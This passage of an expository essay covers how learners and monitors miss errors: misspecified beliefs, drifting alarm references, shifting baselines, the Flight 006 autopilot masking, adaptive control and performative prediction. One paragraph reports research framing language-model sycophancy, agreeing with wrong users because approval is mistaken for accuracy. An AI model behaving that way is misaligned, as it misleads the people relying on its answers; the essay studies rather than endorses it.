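Delegation can remove the opportunity to notice an error. If a firm lets an algorithm set its prices and only checks that the algorithm is running, its managers no longer need to look at the sales data that might have surprised them.

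### A wrong model that fits perfectly

In the cases so far, a learner that paid full attention to its data would have found the error. Full attention isn't always enough, because a misspecified model (a set of assumptions that excludes the truth) sometimes predicts everything the learner sees.

Suppose a team's average output equals its manager's ability plus the quality of the rest of the team. The manager's ability is 6 and team quality is 8, so output averages 14. But the manager is certain that her ability is 10. She therefore infers that team quality is 4 and forecasts an output of 14, which matches the true average. More data on output would only make her more confident that team quality is 4.

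This mistake may be harmless. If she only has to decide how hard to work, and the best effort depends only on the total of 14, she will choose correctly. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) shows that a wrong belief about ability is reliably harmless only when ability and the other unknown affect output through a single combined figure, as they do here.

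### When acting on the estimate makes it worse

Now suppose the manager also chooses how much work to delegate. On a suitable scale, the best amount equals the true quality of the team, and each point of mismatch costs half a point of output:

output = ability + team quality − ½ × |delegation − team quality|

She believes that team quality is 4, so she delegates 4 and expects an output of 14. The right amount is 8, so the mismatch lowers output by 2 points, to an average of 12. She never doubts her own ability, so she concludes that the team is even worse than she thought. A quality of 2.67 would account for the result, because 10 + 2.67 − ½ × (4 − 2.67) = 12. She cuts delegation to 2.67, and output falls again.

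If she stays at each setting long enough for the new results to outweigh the old ones, her estimates develop like this:

| Work she delegates | Average output | Team quality she infers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 2.67 |
| 2.67 | 11.33 | 1.78 |
| 1.78 | 10.89 | 1.19 |
| 0 (the limit) | 10 | 0 |

In the limit, she delegates nothing and gets the output of 10 that she expects. She overestimated herself by 4 points and now underestimates the team by 8. Output is 4 points lower than before she had any choice about delegation.

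The outcome is worse when good delegation matters more. If each point of mismatch lowered the results by only a quarter of a point, her estimate would stop falling at 2.67 instead of 0. Heidhues and colleagues prove a general version of this finding. Higher stakes make the results more disappointing, and because she blames the team for the whole shortfall, her estimate moves further from the right answer.

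Underconfidence does much less harm. A manager who thinks her ability is 2 would initially estimate team quality at 12 and delegate too much. Output would fall below her forecast, and she would lower her estimate of the team, this time towards the truth. Her estimate would settle at 10.67, with an output of 12.67.

Götte and Kozakiewicz tested the theory in a laboratory in Bonn (*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, 2022). Their 171 participants took an IQ test and then repeatedly guessed a hidden number between −10 and 10. After each guess they saw another number, which depended on the hidden number and on how well they had done in the test relative to others. In one condition, but not in the control, it also depended on how good their guess was, just as the manager's output depends on her delegation.

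Overconfident participants became increasingly wrong about the hidden number when the feedback depended on their guesses, and the difference from the control condition was significant. The effect was smaller than the theory predicts because some people revised their opinion of themselves, which the manager never does. The share of participants with an accurate view of their own performance rose from 7.6% to 25%, but almost 80% of those who began overconfident remained so. In a second study with 155 people, the figure depended on somebody else's test score. Overconfident participants, who were more willing to lower their opinion of a stranger than of themselves, made smaller errors in this study.

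### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The manager's resting point is an example of a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced to describe people who learn with false assumptions. Each player has a set of possible accounts of how actions lead to consequences, and the set may leave out the true one. The equilibrium has two conditions:

1. Each player's strategy is the best one given their belief.
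2. Each player believes only in the accounts from their set that come closest to the truth.

Closeness here means a low value of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a single player it is averaged over the actions the player takes:

K(θ) = Σₐ π(a) Σᵧ Q(y|a) ln[Q(y|a) / Q_θ(y|a)]

Q(y|a) is the true probability of consequence y after action a, Q_θ(y|a) is its probability according to account θ, and π(a) is how often the player takes action a. K is zero if the account gives the right probabilities for every action the player takes. Actions the player never takes have no weight in K, so a change in behaviour can change which account fits best.

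A player in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, unlike one in a self-confirming equilibrium, can be wrong about events they see every day, as long as no other belief they consider fits the data better.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Each student performs twice, and both scores are pure luck, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes that the second score equals the first plus some effect of the feedback. Students who score above average the first time average about 0.8 on that performance and 0 on the next, so the instructor concludes that praise lowers scores by about 0.8 and, by the same reasoning, that criticism raises them by as much. The instructor then starts to criticise students who did slightly better than average, because the expected improvement seems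 worth a small dishonesty.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But it may never settle. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies learners who pick an account at random, with probability proportional to its current credibility, and act on it. A firm might have two false accounts of demand, and the price it sets when acting on either one might produce evidence for the other. Its prices would then keep changing indefinitely, however much data it collected, even if its customers' behaviour stayed the same.

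Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply a related concept to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In their account, a model's assumptions don't separate approval from accuracy, so it treats the approval it gets for agreeing as a sign that it was accurate, and agreement remains its best response. They report that experiments on six model families matched the theory's predictions. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded agreement directly, though the models may well behave as if they had such beliefs.

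### When does surprise expose a false model?

A false model can make accurate predictions, so a learner may never be surprised enough to question it. The manager, for example, isn't surprised at her resting point. Heidhues and colleagues prove that if she subtracted her forecasts from an infinite record of results, the leftover noise would have exactly the distribution she expected.

The instructor's predictions are wrong, but the errors cancel out. The instructor predicts that a praised student who scored 2 will score about 1.2 next time, and that one who scored 0.2 will score about −0.6. Both actually average 0, so the first prediction is too high, the second is too low, and the average error across all praised students is zero. To see the problem, the instructor would have to compare the errors for different starting scores, which is the kind of summary Hanna and colleagues gave the seaweed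 farmers.

A learner also needs a better explanation before surprising data will lead it to reject its model. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin flips is extremely unlikely, yet nobody stops believing a coin is fair after seeing an ordinary one. A thousand heads in a row would change their mind, because a two-headed coin is an obvious and much better explanation. Even then, someone who gives up a false model may adopt another false one that fits better.

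The objection is right when a person's decisions make them track the data that contradict their model and a better explanation is available to them. More varied actions can supply such data. If the manager occasionally had to delegate 8, she would expect an output of 6 and get 14. If she insists that her own ability is 10, no single value for team quality can explain both this result and the 10 she gets when she delegates nothing. She would have to doubt her ability or accept the contradiction.

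She is unlikely to try this on her own, because she calculates that delegating 8 would lower the team's output by 4 points, when it would actually raise it by 4.

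## How can a fault grow while every reading stays normal?

The overconfident manager stopped being surprised because she adjusted her estimate of the team until it matched her results. Something similar can happen in a machine without beliefs. An alarm compares a reading with a reference level, the value that counts as normal, and stays silent while the two are close. They can stay close as a fault grows if the reference moves with the fault, or if a controller counteracts the fault and holds the reading where it should be.

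### A reference that follows the drift

Engineers often let a monitor update its own reference because sensors age and conditions change, and an alarm that went off at every change of season would be useless. A common method moves the reference a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new reading.

Suppose the monitored quantity drifts by d at every step, and let g be the gap between the latest reading and the reference. The reference closes αg of the gap, which leaves (1 − α)g, and then the quantity drifts by another d:

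next gap = (1 − α)g + d

The gap g grows until the amount the reference closes in each step, αg, equals the amount the drift adds, d. The gap then stays at d/α, no matter how far the quantity has moved.

For example, suppose readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm goes off when a reading is more than 3 away from the reference. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the gap settles at 0.5. After 200 steps the quantity has moved by 10 standard deviations, but the gap is still 0.5. The alarm goes off on about one reading in 370 when nothing is wrong. With a gap of 0.5 it goes off on about one in 155, and few operators would notice the difference.

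If the reference had stayed at its starting value, the gap would have reached 3 by step 60. From then on, at least half of all readings would have set off the alarm.

The moving reference makes the alarm sensitive to the speed of a drift rather than its total size. With α = 0.1, only a drift of 0.3 or more per step brings the settled gap up to 3. A slower reference catches slower drifts, but it also takes longer to accept a harmless change:

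| Fraction closed per step (α) | Gap under a drift of 0.05 per step | Steps to absorb 90% of a harmless jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Settles at 0.5 | 22 |
| 0.01 | Passes 3 at about step 91, settles at 5 | 230 |
| 0 (fixed) | Reaches 3 at step 60, keeps growing | Never |

The self-zeroing thermostat was the extreme case, with α = 1. Its software closed the whole gap every week, so a drift of 0.2 degrees a week never showed as more than 0.2 degrees.

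### Human standards that move

People also judge against a moving reference, often without meaning to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. The students said whether each dot was blue. For one group, 50% of the dots in the first 200 trials came from the blue half of the range, and this share then fell in stages to 6%. By the last 200 trials, students in this group were more likely to call a given dot blue than at the start. The judgments of students who saw 50% throughout did not change.

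The shift proved hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become less common. In another experiment, with 91 students, they asked some to judge consistently and offered others a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The bonus seems to have reduced the shift but did not remove it, and the request alone did not reduce it. The shift was also about the same whether the share of blue dots dropped to 6% suddenly or gradually. The formula would predict this, because several hundred trials are more than enough for a reference to adjust to a sudden change.

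The effect also appeared in less trivial judgments. In an experiment with 48 students, those who saw threatening faces become rare began to judge neutral faces as threatening more often. People acting as an ethics board rejected borderline research proposals more often when clearly unethical ones became rare.

In all these cases the concept widens as the problem shrinks, so someone who counts problems will underestimate the improvement. Another of the experiments tested the opposite change, which is more relevant to a growing fault. Among its 22 students, those who saw blue dots rise from 6% to 50% became less likely to call a given dot blue. A factory inspector whose standard shifted like this would pass more borderline parts as bad parts became common, and the number of rejected parts would understate how many were bad.

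The participants were small groups of Harvard students, mostly looking at dots. People do not always adjust in this direction. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point to many studies, mostly on visual search, in which people miss a higher share of targets when targets are rare. They become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target, which is the opposite of what happened with the dots. Whether people get feedback on their answers partly determines which effect appears. The visual search pattern is safer when a fault is growing, because people would miss a smaller share of cases as cases became more common.

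### Shifting baselines in fisheries

A group's reference can move even if no member changes their mind, because new members bring their own idea of normal. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this problem "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation takes the fish stocks it first encountered as the natural state and measures losses from there.

Suppose a fish stock loses one percentage point of its original size every year, and fishers work for 40 years. After 80 years, 80% of the stock has gone. The longest-serving fishers have seen only the second half of that decline, a loss of 40 points, and if careers are evenly spread, the average fisher has seen a loss of 20. That average was the same after 50 years, just as the gap in the formula stays at d/α.

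Older and beginner fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, disagree in the way this predicts. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73% of older beach-seine fishers recognised one shark species as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare in the region. Some fish that earlier fishers ignored or used only as bait have become the main catch.

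Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies that compared people of different ages or levels of experience. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction. The pattern was strongest for depleted natural resources, mostly fish (22 of 23 measures), and weaker for climate change (24 of 31). The size of the difference varied a lot. The youngest generation of Italian fishers named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest, but some other studies found almost no difference between generations.

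The review is good evidence that the pattern is common, but weaker evidence about how much it matters. Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result regardless of its size or statistical significance. The studies scored only 2 out of 5 for quality on average, and fisheries researchers who found no age difference may not have published. Researchers who survey old and young people also can't tell a young person's low baseline from an old person's rosy memory without catch records or other evidence from the time.

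Officials can adopt a shifted baseline too. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* describes how a British conservation agency set restoration goals in 2012 for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. The agency based its goals on data from the previous ten years, although historical records show vast ecological changes since the early nineteenth century. Meeting those goals would therefore restore the area only to an already impoverished state.

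People can also underestimate an improvement. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* counts this as the same syndrome and argues that the public needs to perceive trends accurately to hold governments and companies to their promises.

### Drift that a fixed reference misses

A system can miss drift even when its reference stays fixed. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested this with four simulated walking robots. Each robot had a model that predicted its next sensor readings from its current readings and its action. If the predictions got worse, something had presumably gone wrong with the robot's surroundings or its sensors.

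Each test lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong began adding a steadily growing error to the robot's velocity readings. Three kinds of detector checked the prediction errors for an unusual average, variance or individual value. All of them used a baseline from before the drift, so a shifting baseline can't explain what they missed.

Every detector had a sharp threshold for the rate of drift. It almost never responded below that rate and almost always responded a little above it. The threshold depended on the robot and on the detector's settings. For one robot, it ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 per step, in the units of the sensor readings.

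Drift measured against a fixed reference builds up over time, but here it had only 700 steps to do so. A very slow drift would still have been smaller than the ordinary noise when the test ended, which may be one reason for the threshold. Longer tests would probably have lowered the threshold.

Hong trained small, medium and large prediction models. The larger ones predicted more accurately, but the thresholds hardly changed, because the detectors measured each error relative to the model's usual errors. Hopper, the one-legged robot, had the most accurate predictions of the four robots and also the highest thresholds.

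Hong also tested an error that rose and fell in a regular wave, repeating every 100 steps. No detector responded to it at any strength. Hong attributes this to the upward and downward swings cancelling out, and concludes that monitors of this kind fundamentally cannot detect periodic drift.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. At a given setting, the wave shifted the readings by at most the setting's value, while the steady drift had shifted them by 700 times that value by the end. The strongest wave shifted them by at most 0.5, which a steady drift of 0.001 per step would reach after 500 steps. The detectors also used squared prediction errors, which can't cancel each other because they are never negative. A larger wave might well have set the detectors off.

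Hopper sometimes failed too quickly for any detector to help. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is a fragile robot that falls in about half of its tests even with almost no drift, and two of the other three robots did not have this problem. When Hopper fell this quickly, the detectors may have had a usable signal but too little time to act on it.

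### Control that cancels the symptoms

So far the faulty quantity has moved and the alarm has failed to respond. A controller can stop the quantity from moving at all.

Suppose a boiler runs at 60% of its power to hold a house at 20 degrees, and a crack slowly opens around a window. The boiler goes up to 70%, then 80%, and the thermometer reads 20 throughout. If the crack keeps widening after the boiler reaches 100%, the house gets colder, and the family notices the problem only then, when the boiler has no spare power to make up for it.

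The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, so that the trend becomes apparent only when it is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems also monitor their variables for unusual movements. She also thought that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because the graceful degradation that engineers often praise makes failures harder to spot.

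### China Airlines Flight 006

An accident two years later followed this pattern closely. On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 was carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. The engine went out about a minute and a half later. The *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorder.

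An aircraft with more thrust on the left than on the right turns and rolls to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it used control surfaces on the wings, and the control wheel in the cockpit turned left as they moved.

| Time | Control wheel | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | Centred | Level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
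| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

Until 10:13:58, the instrument that shows the angle of the wings showed level flight or a slight left bank. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the falling airspeed, only the control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse, and the captain did not normally include the wheel in his instrument scan.

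The captain was watching the airspeed. He switched off the autopilot at about 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster, and the aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud. It fell more than 30,000 feet in about two and a half minutes before he regained control at 9,500 feet. Two people suffered serious injuries, and the aircraft lost parts of its tail.

According to the NTSB, the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". If the captain had flown by hand, as recommended in his training for an engine failure, he would have had to make the growing correction himself and would probably have noticed it.

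Masking explains only part of the accident. For the last 50 seconds before the captain took over, the instruments showed a steepening bank to the right, but he didn't look at them. The NTSB therefore gave his preoccupation with the engine trouble and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. He knew that an engine had failed, but the autopilot hid how much correction it was applying and therefore how little it had left.

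### Why good control hides its own parameters

Steady control can also prevent a system from learning how its own actions work. Let y be a deviation from the target and u the controller's response, and suppose that

y next = a·y + b·u

Here a is the share of a deviation that would remain if the controller did nothing, and b is the strength of its response. If the controller always applies u = −0.5y, then

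y next = (a − 0.5b)·y

The records therefore reveal a − 0.5b but neither a nor b. If deviations halve at every step, a = 1 with b = 1 fits the records perfectly, and so do many other pairs. These pairs would behave very differently under another controller:

| a, b | With u = −0.5y | With no control | With u = −1.5y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Deviation halves | Stays the same | Halves and changes sign |
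| 0.8, 0.6 | Deviation halves | Shrinks by a fifth | Almost vanishes |
| 1.5, 2 | Deviation halves | Grows by half | Grows by half and changes sign |

More records don't help, and neither do random disturbances from outside, because the controller always sets u from y by the same rule. The records therefore lack the evidence that would separate the three cases, so a wrong estimate of a and b can be an adaptive blind spot.

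Anderson (2005) concludes in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* that a model identified under one controller holds only for a limited range of controllers. An adaptive system that changes its controller based on such a model may make itself unstable. Anderson thinks practitioners who distrust adaptive control have had good reason to.

Control engineers use the term "persistent excitation" for the condition that rules this problem out. Roughly, the signals must keep varying in enough different ways that only one set of parameters fits. More exactly, let z be the pair (y, u), written as a column. There must be some window length m and some positive number c such that, over every window of m steps,

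Σ z·zᵀ ≥ c·I

I is the identity matrix, and the inequality means that every combination of y and u varies by at least a minimum amount. Under the controller u = −0.5y, z always lies along the direction (1, −0.5), so the combination 0.5y + u is always zero and the condition fails.

### Bursting

An adaptive controller that lacks this variation may run steadily for a long time, suddenly oscillate, and then settle again. Anderson described this behaviour, known as bursting, in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), and showed that several well-known estimation algorithms could produce it.

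To see how a burst can happen in the example, suppose the true values are a = 1.5 and b = 2. During the quiet period, small disturbances that the model leaves out shift the estimates, and the data don't correct them as long as the estimates still satisfy a − 0.5b = 0.5. They drift to a = 0.8 and b = 0.6.

The controller now uses these estimates to choose a response that should cancel each deviation in one step, which is u = −(0.8/0.6)y, or about −1.33y. In reality this gives

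y next = (1.5 − 2 × 1.33)·y ≈ −1.17y

Each deviation changes sign and grows by about a sixth, so the output swings more and more widely. These swings show that a − 1.33b is about −1.17, while the earlier records showed only that a − 0.5b is 0.5. Only a = 1.5 and b = 2 satisfy both equations. Once the controller has learned these values, it applies the right response and the output settles. The estimates may then start to wander again.

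A reviewer of Anderson's 1985 paper remarked that bursts do not occur with the algorithms in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich. However, *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997) derives a limit on the worst-case performance of a wide class of estimation algorithms when the signals vary too little. Even an algorithm that prevents bursts can't recover information that is missing from the data.

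### What the remedies cost

A fixed reference exposes slow drift, but it also turns every lasting change into an alarm. In the earlier example, if a quantity shifts harmlessly by 3 standard deviations, half of all later readings will set off the alarm until someone resets it. By then the operators may have learned to ignore it. Bainbridge observed that many flashing red lights confuse operators rather than help them.

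Hong had trouble with false alarms even in simulation. For the two-legged Walker2d robot, between 12% and 44% of tests with almost no drift set off an alarm, depending on the detector's settings. Hong also tried CUSUM, a classic method that adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit. CUSUM suits slow drift in principle, but it raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift, because it assumes steady noise and the robots' prediction errors were not steady.

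It also matters when someone sets the reference. The Dogger Bank targets would have been poor even if the agency had never changed them, because it drew them up after most of the damage had been done.

Whether a reference should move depends on what it is for. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper's idea of a ripe banana should widen when yellow ones run out, but a police officer's idea of assault shouldn't widen to include jaywalking when violent crime falls. A limit that protects people from harm should usually stay fixed unless someone has a separate reason to change it. NASA's engineers moved such a limit when they came to accept space shuttle damage that they had first treated as a warning. A frozen test set can serve as the fixed reference for AI models.

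A monitor can often keep both kinds of reference. In the earlier example, the drift doesn't show in the gap because the reference has absorbed it, so an operator could compare the reference with its own starting value. Because the reference averages many readings, it is much less noisy than any one of them, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. It would move by three times that amount around step 22, well before the gap from a fixed reference reached 3. Quality engineers use charts based on this idea, but the charts can't distinguish a fault from a harmless change, so somebody still has to investigate.

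For a controller that hides its own parameters, Anderson's 1985 remedy was to add input signals with rich spectra, meaning that they vary at many different frequencies. In the example, the controller could add a small random nudge w to its usual response, so that u = −0.5y + w. Then

y next = (a − 0.5b)·y + b·w

The nudge doesn't depend on y, so its effect on the output reveals b.

Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects the output at every step, the true b is 2, and the engineer wants to estimate b to within about 0.25. Nudges with a standard deviation of 0.1 would widen the output's scatter by only 2%, but the estimate would take about 1,600 steps. Nudges of 0.5 would need only about 64 steps but would widen the scatter by 41%. A factory might tolerate the smaller nudges continuously. But if the system can change completely within a few hundred steps, the smaller nudges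 are too slow, and the engineer would need the larger ones.

Testing the people who watch the system is harder. Artificial failures would give bored operators something to detect, but Bainbridge thought making the computer fail more often was a mistake, because the operators would stop trusting it. She was more open to letting them control the process by hand for a short period each shift, which would at least keep up their skills.

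Monitoring the controller's effort takes less work than disturbing the system, because the controller already produces the information. The boiler's power and the aircraft's control wheel both showed the fault while the temperature and the wings looked normal. Someone still has to judge how much effort is normal, and too low a threshold would produce alarms in turbulence or ordinary turns. On Flight 006, an alert at half of the autopilot's limit would have gone off by 10:13:10, when the wings were still nearly level, 100 seconds before the captain took over.

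## What happens when predictions change the outcomes that test them?

The autopilot on Flight 006 hid a fault by acting on the quantity that the instruments measured. People who act on a prediction can likewise change the outcome that would have tested it. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic app that predicts a clear road sends drivers there and congests it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2021). Performative predictions change what happens, whereas the forecasts in the urn model of predictive policing changed only which crimes police recorded.

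Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any influential forecast would alter the economy, according to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps.

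Suppose a candidate would win 30% of the vote after a forecast of 0%, and every extra point in the forecast adds half a point of support. The only forecast that comes true is then 60%, because 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60.

However, a forecast can come true and still be a bad one to publish. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are always achievable, no matter how they influence the data, but shows that they are often undesirable.

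### Stable models and optimal models

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on recent outcomes, deploy it and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues define two goals for this process. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss (a measure of prediction error) on the data that it produces itself, so retraining returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data which that other model would produce. In symbols, let D(θ) be the data that result from deploying model θ:

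stable: θ minimises Loss(θ, D(θ_stable)), and the minimum is at θ_stable

optimal: θ minimises Loss(θ, D(θ))

A version of their coin example shows the difference. Suppose a forecaster predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the coin then lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The two probabilities are equal when θ = 0.25, so the stable prediction is 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

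The optimal prediction is 83%. It makes the coin land heads about 77% of the time, so the forecaster overstates the chance of heads. But the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because the coin has become more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing the outcome steering, as opposed to learning. The prediction is optimal only in the sense that its loss is low, and a platform could achieve a low loss by making its users more predictable, whether or not they benefit.

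Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if predictions influence the data only weakly and the loss function curves strongly enough. When the influence is stronger, the two models can be far apart. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) studies predictions that also make outcomes more scattered, and finds simple cases where the stable model's loss is double the minimum. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases where retraining converges to the model with the highest loss.

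A company can check whether its model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes. This test can't show whether the model is optimal, because the data come only from the model the company deployed and give no evidence about what would happen under a different one.

### Two videos of equal quality

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple model of retraining. His example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video, and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. The expected watch time is

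watch time = s + β × prediction

Here s is the stable signal, the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. β is the strength of the feedback. Retraining sets the next prediction to the average watch time that the last one produced, so

next prediction = s + β × prediction

At a fixed point the two predictions are equal. Call their common value f. Then f = s + βf, so f(1 − β) = s and

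f = s / (1 − β)

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to this point by β, so retraining converges if β is between −1 and 1.

Now suppose videos A and B are equally good, with s = 1 minute. A is a short clip that people watch if it appears in front of them, so its β is 0.8. B is a lecture that most viewers look up by name, so its β is 0.2. The platform starts by predicting 1 minute for both:

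| Round | Prediction for A | Watch time of A | Prediction for B | Watch time of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.44 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.95 | 1.24 | 1.248 |
| Limit | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the limit, both forecasts of watch time are exactly right, but the platform makes an error if it treats them as measures of quality. For example, if it paid creators in proportion to predicted watch time as a reward for quality, it would pay A's creator four times as much as B's for equally good work.

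In round 1 the predictions measured quality correctly but forecast watch time incorrectly. Retraining corrected the forecasts but made the predictions a bad measure of quality. This is an adaptive blind spot for a platform that cares about quality, because retraining created an error that always favours videos that respond strongly to promotion, and the watch-time data provide no signal for correcting it.

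### The evidence disappears when the model settles

The platform could have discovered the problem from its own records. Hardt shows that two successive updates are enough to recover β, because subtracting one update from the next removes s:

β = (third prediction − second prediction) / (second prediction − first prediction)

For A, β = (2.44 − 1.8) / (1.8 − 1) = 0.8, so the stable signal is s = 1.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. The same calculation for B gives β = 0.2 and also s = 1, so the videos are equally good.

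Once the model has converged, both differences are zero and the formula gives 0/0. The platform learns only that 5 = s + 5β from A. This is true of a video with s = 1 and β = 0.8, one with s = 4 and β = 0.2, or one with s = 5 that promotion doesn't affect. As with the controller that lacked persistent excitation, more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

Old records would still help if the platform kept them, but real averages are noisy, and B's predictions soon change by less than half a second per round. Hardt also notes that the formula stops working if the environment drifts. If A's quality rises from 1 to 1.2 between the first two rounds, its predictions go from 1 to 1.8 to 2.64, and the formula gives β = 1.05. The platform would conclude that feedback was going to make the predictions grow without limit, when the video had just got better.

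A platform with a converged model can create new evidence by deliberately changing its behaviour. It could show A to some randomly chosen visitors as though it had predicted 4 instead of 5. If their average watch time fell to 4.2, the platform would know that β is 0.8. This assumes that a visitor's watch time depends on what the platform shows that visitor, not on how popular the video has become with others.

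### When retraining finds the stable signal

Hardt's main result is more encouraging than the example of the two videos. If β is the same for every video, each stable prediction is the same multiple of the video's quality, s. With β = 0.8, videos of quality 1 and 2 get predictions of 5 and 10, which are too high but have the correct order and ratio.

If β is 1 or more, plain retraining never settles. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, which here means adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss. The update and its fixed point become

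next prediction = (s + β × prediction) / (1 + δ)

f = s / (1 + δ − β)

With a positive β, retraining now converges whenever δ is larger than β − 1. For example, with β = 1.5 and δ = 3, the videos of quality 1 and 2 get predictions of 0.4 and 0.8. This preserves the relative sizes but not the absolute level, which Hardt calls converging to the direction of the stable signal. If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after every round, which also works for any positive β. Even if clicks depend 90% on display and 10% on quality, retraining eventually settles on quality.

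However, the guarantee about direction holds only if the feedback is equally strong for every item, and Hardt shows that the direction can be wrong when β varies. Regularisation still helps in the two-video example. With δ = 3, the predictions are about 0.31 for A and 0.26 for B, so the model overrates A by 19% relative to B rather than 300%.

The regularised model forecasts very poorly, though. Visitors would watch A for 1.25 minutes, four times the prediction. An engineer who compared the two models only on forecasting accuracy would pick the one with the less accurate estimates of quality.

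The stable signal also may not be what the platform wants. It reflects everything that attracts viewers regardless of the model's predictions, which could include misleading titles as well as good videos.

### Training on a model's own output

Developers create a similar loop when they train language models on text that earlier models wrote. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described how this can fail, and called the failure model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) summarises it as a process in which a model trained repeatedly on its own output gradually forgets the original data and ends up producing uniform, often meaningless text.

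One reason a model trained on another model's output can lose rare phrases is that each round of training uses a finite sample. Suppose a model uses a phrase in one sentence out of 10,000 on average, and it generates 10,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. A successor trained only on those sentences may never produce the phrase, so later training data won't show that it is missing.

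Later work found that real data can stabilise the loop. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says collapse is inevitable when training uses only synthetic data, but reports several studies in which accumulating real data instead of replacing it reduced the problem. Hardt explains this with the same mathematics as before, using real text as the stable signal. If 10% of each round's training data is new real text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and real text shrinks by 10% per round, so it halves in about seven rounds.

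Developers usually keep their old data too, which makes this correction much slower because old synthetic text stays in the pool along with the old real text. If each addition to the growing pool is still 10% real text, Hardt's formula implies that halving the gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

These calculations assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round, so they leave out the sampling losses that make rare phrases vanish. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs of stability that require an accurate first model and a high share of real data. It also cites a result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Real data clearly help, but no single share seems safe for every model.

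### A model that harms patients and looks better for it

In medicine, a model can look more accurate because it has made some patients worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival.

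The hospital gives radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours because they live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the hospital treats patients who don't benefit and withholds radiotherapy from those who would.

Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, 60 and 20 survive. The new policy therefore raises deaths within six months from 100 to 120.

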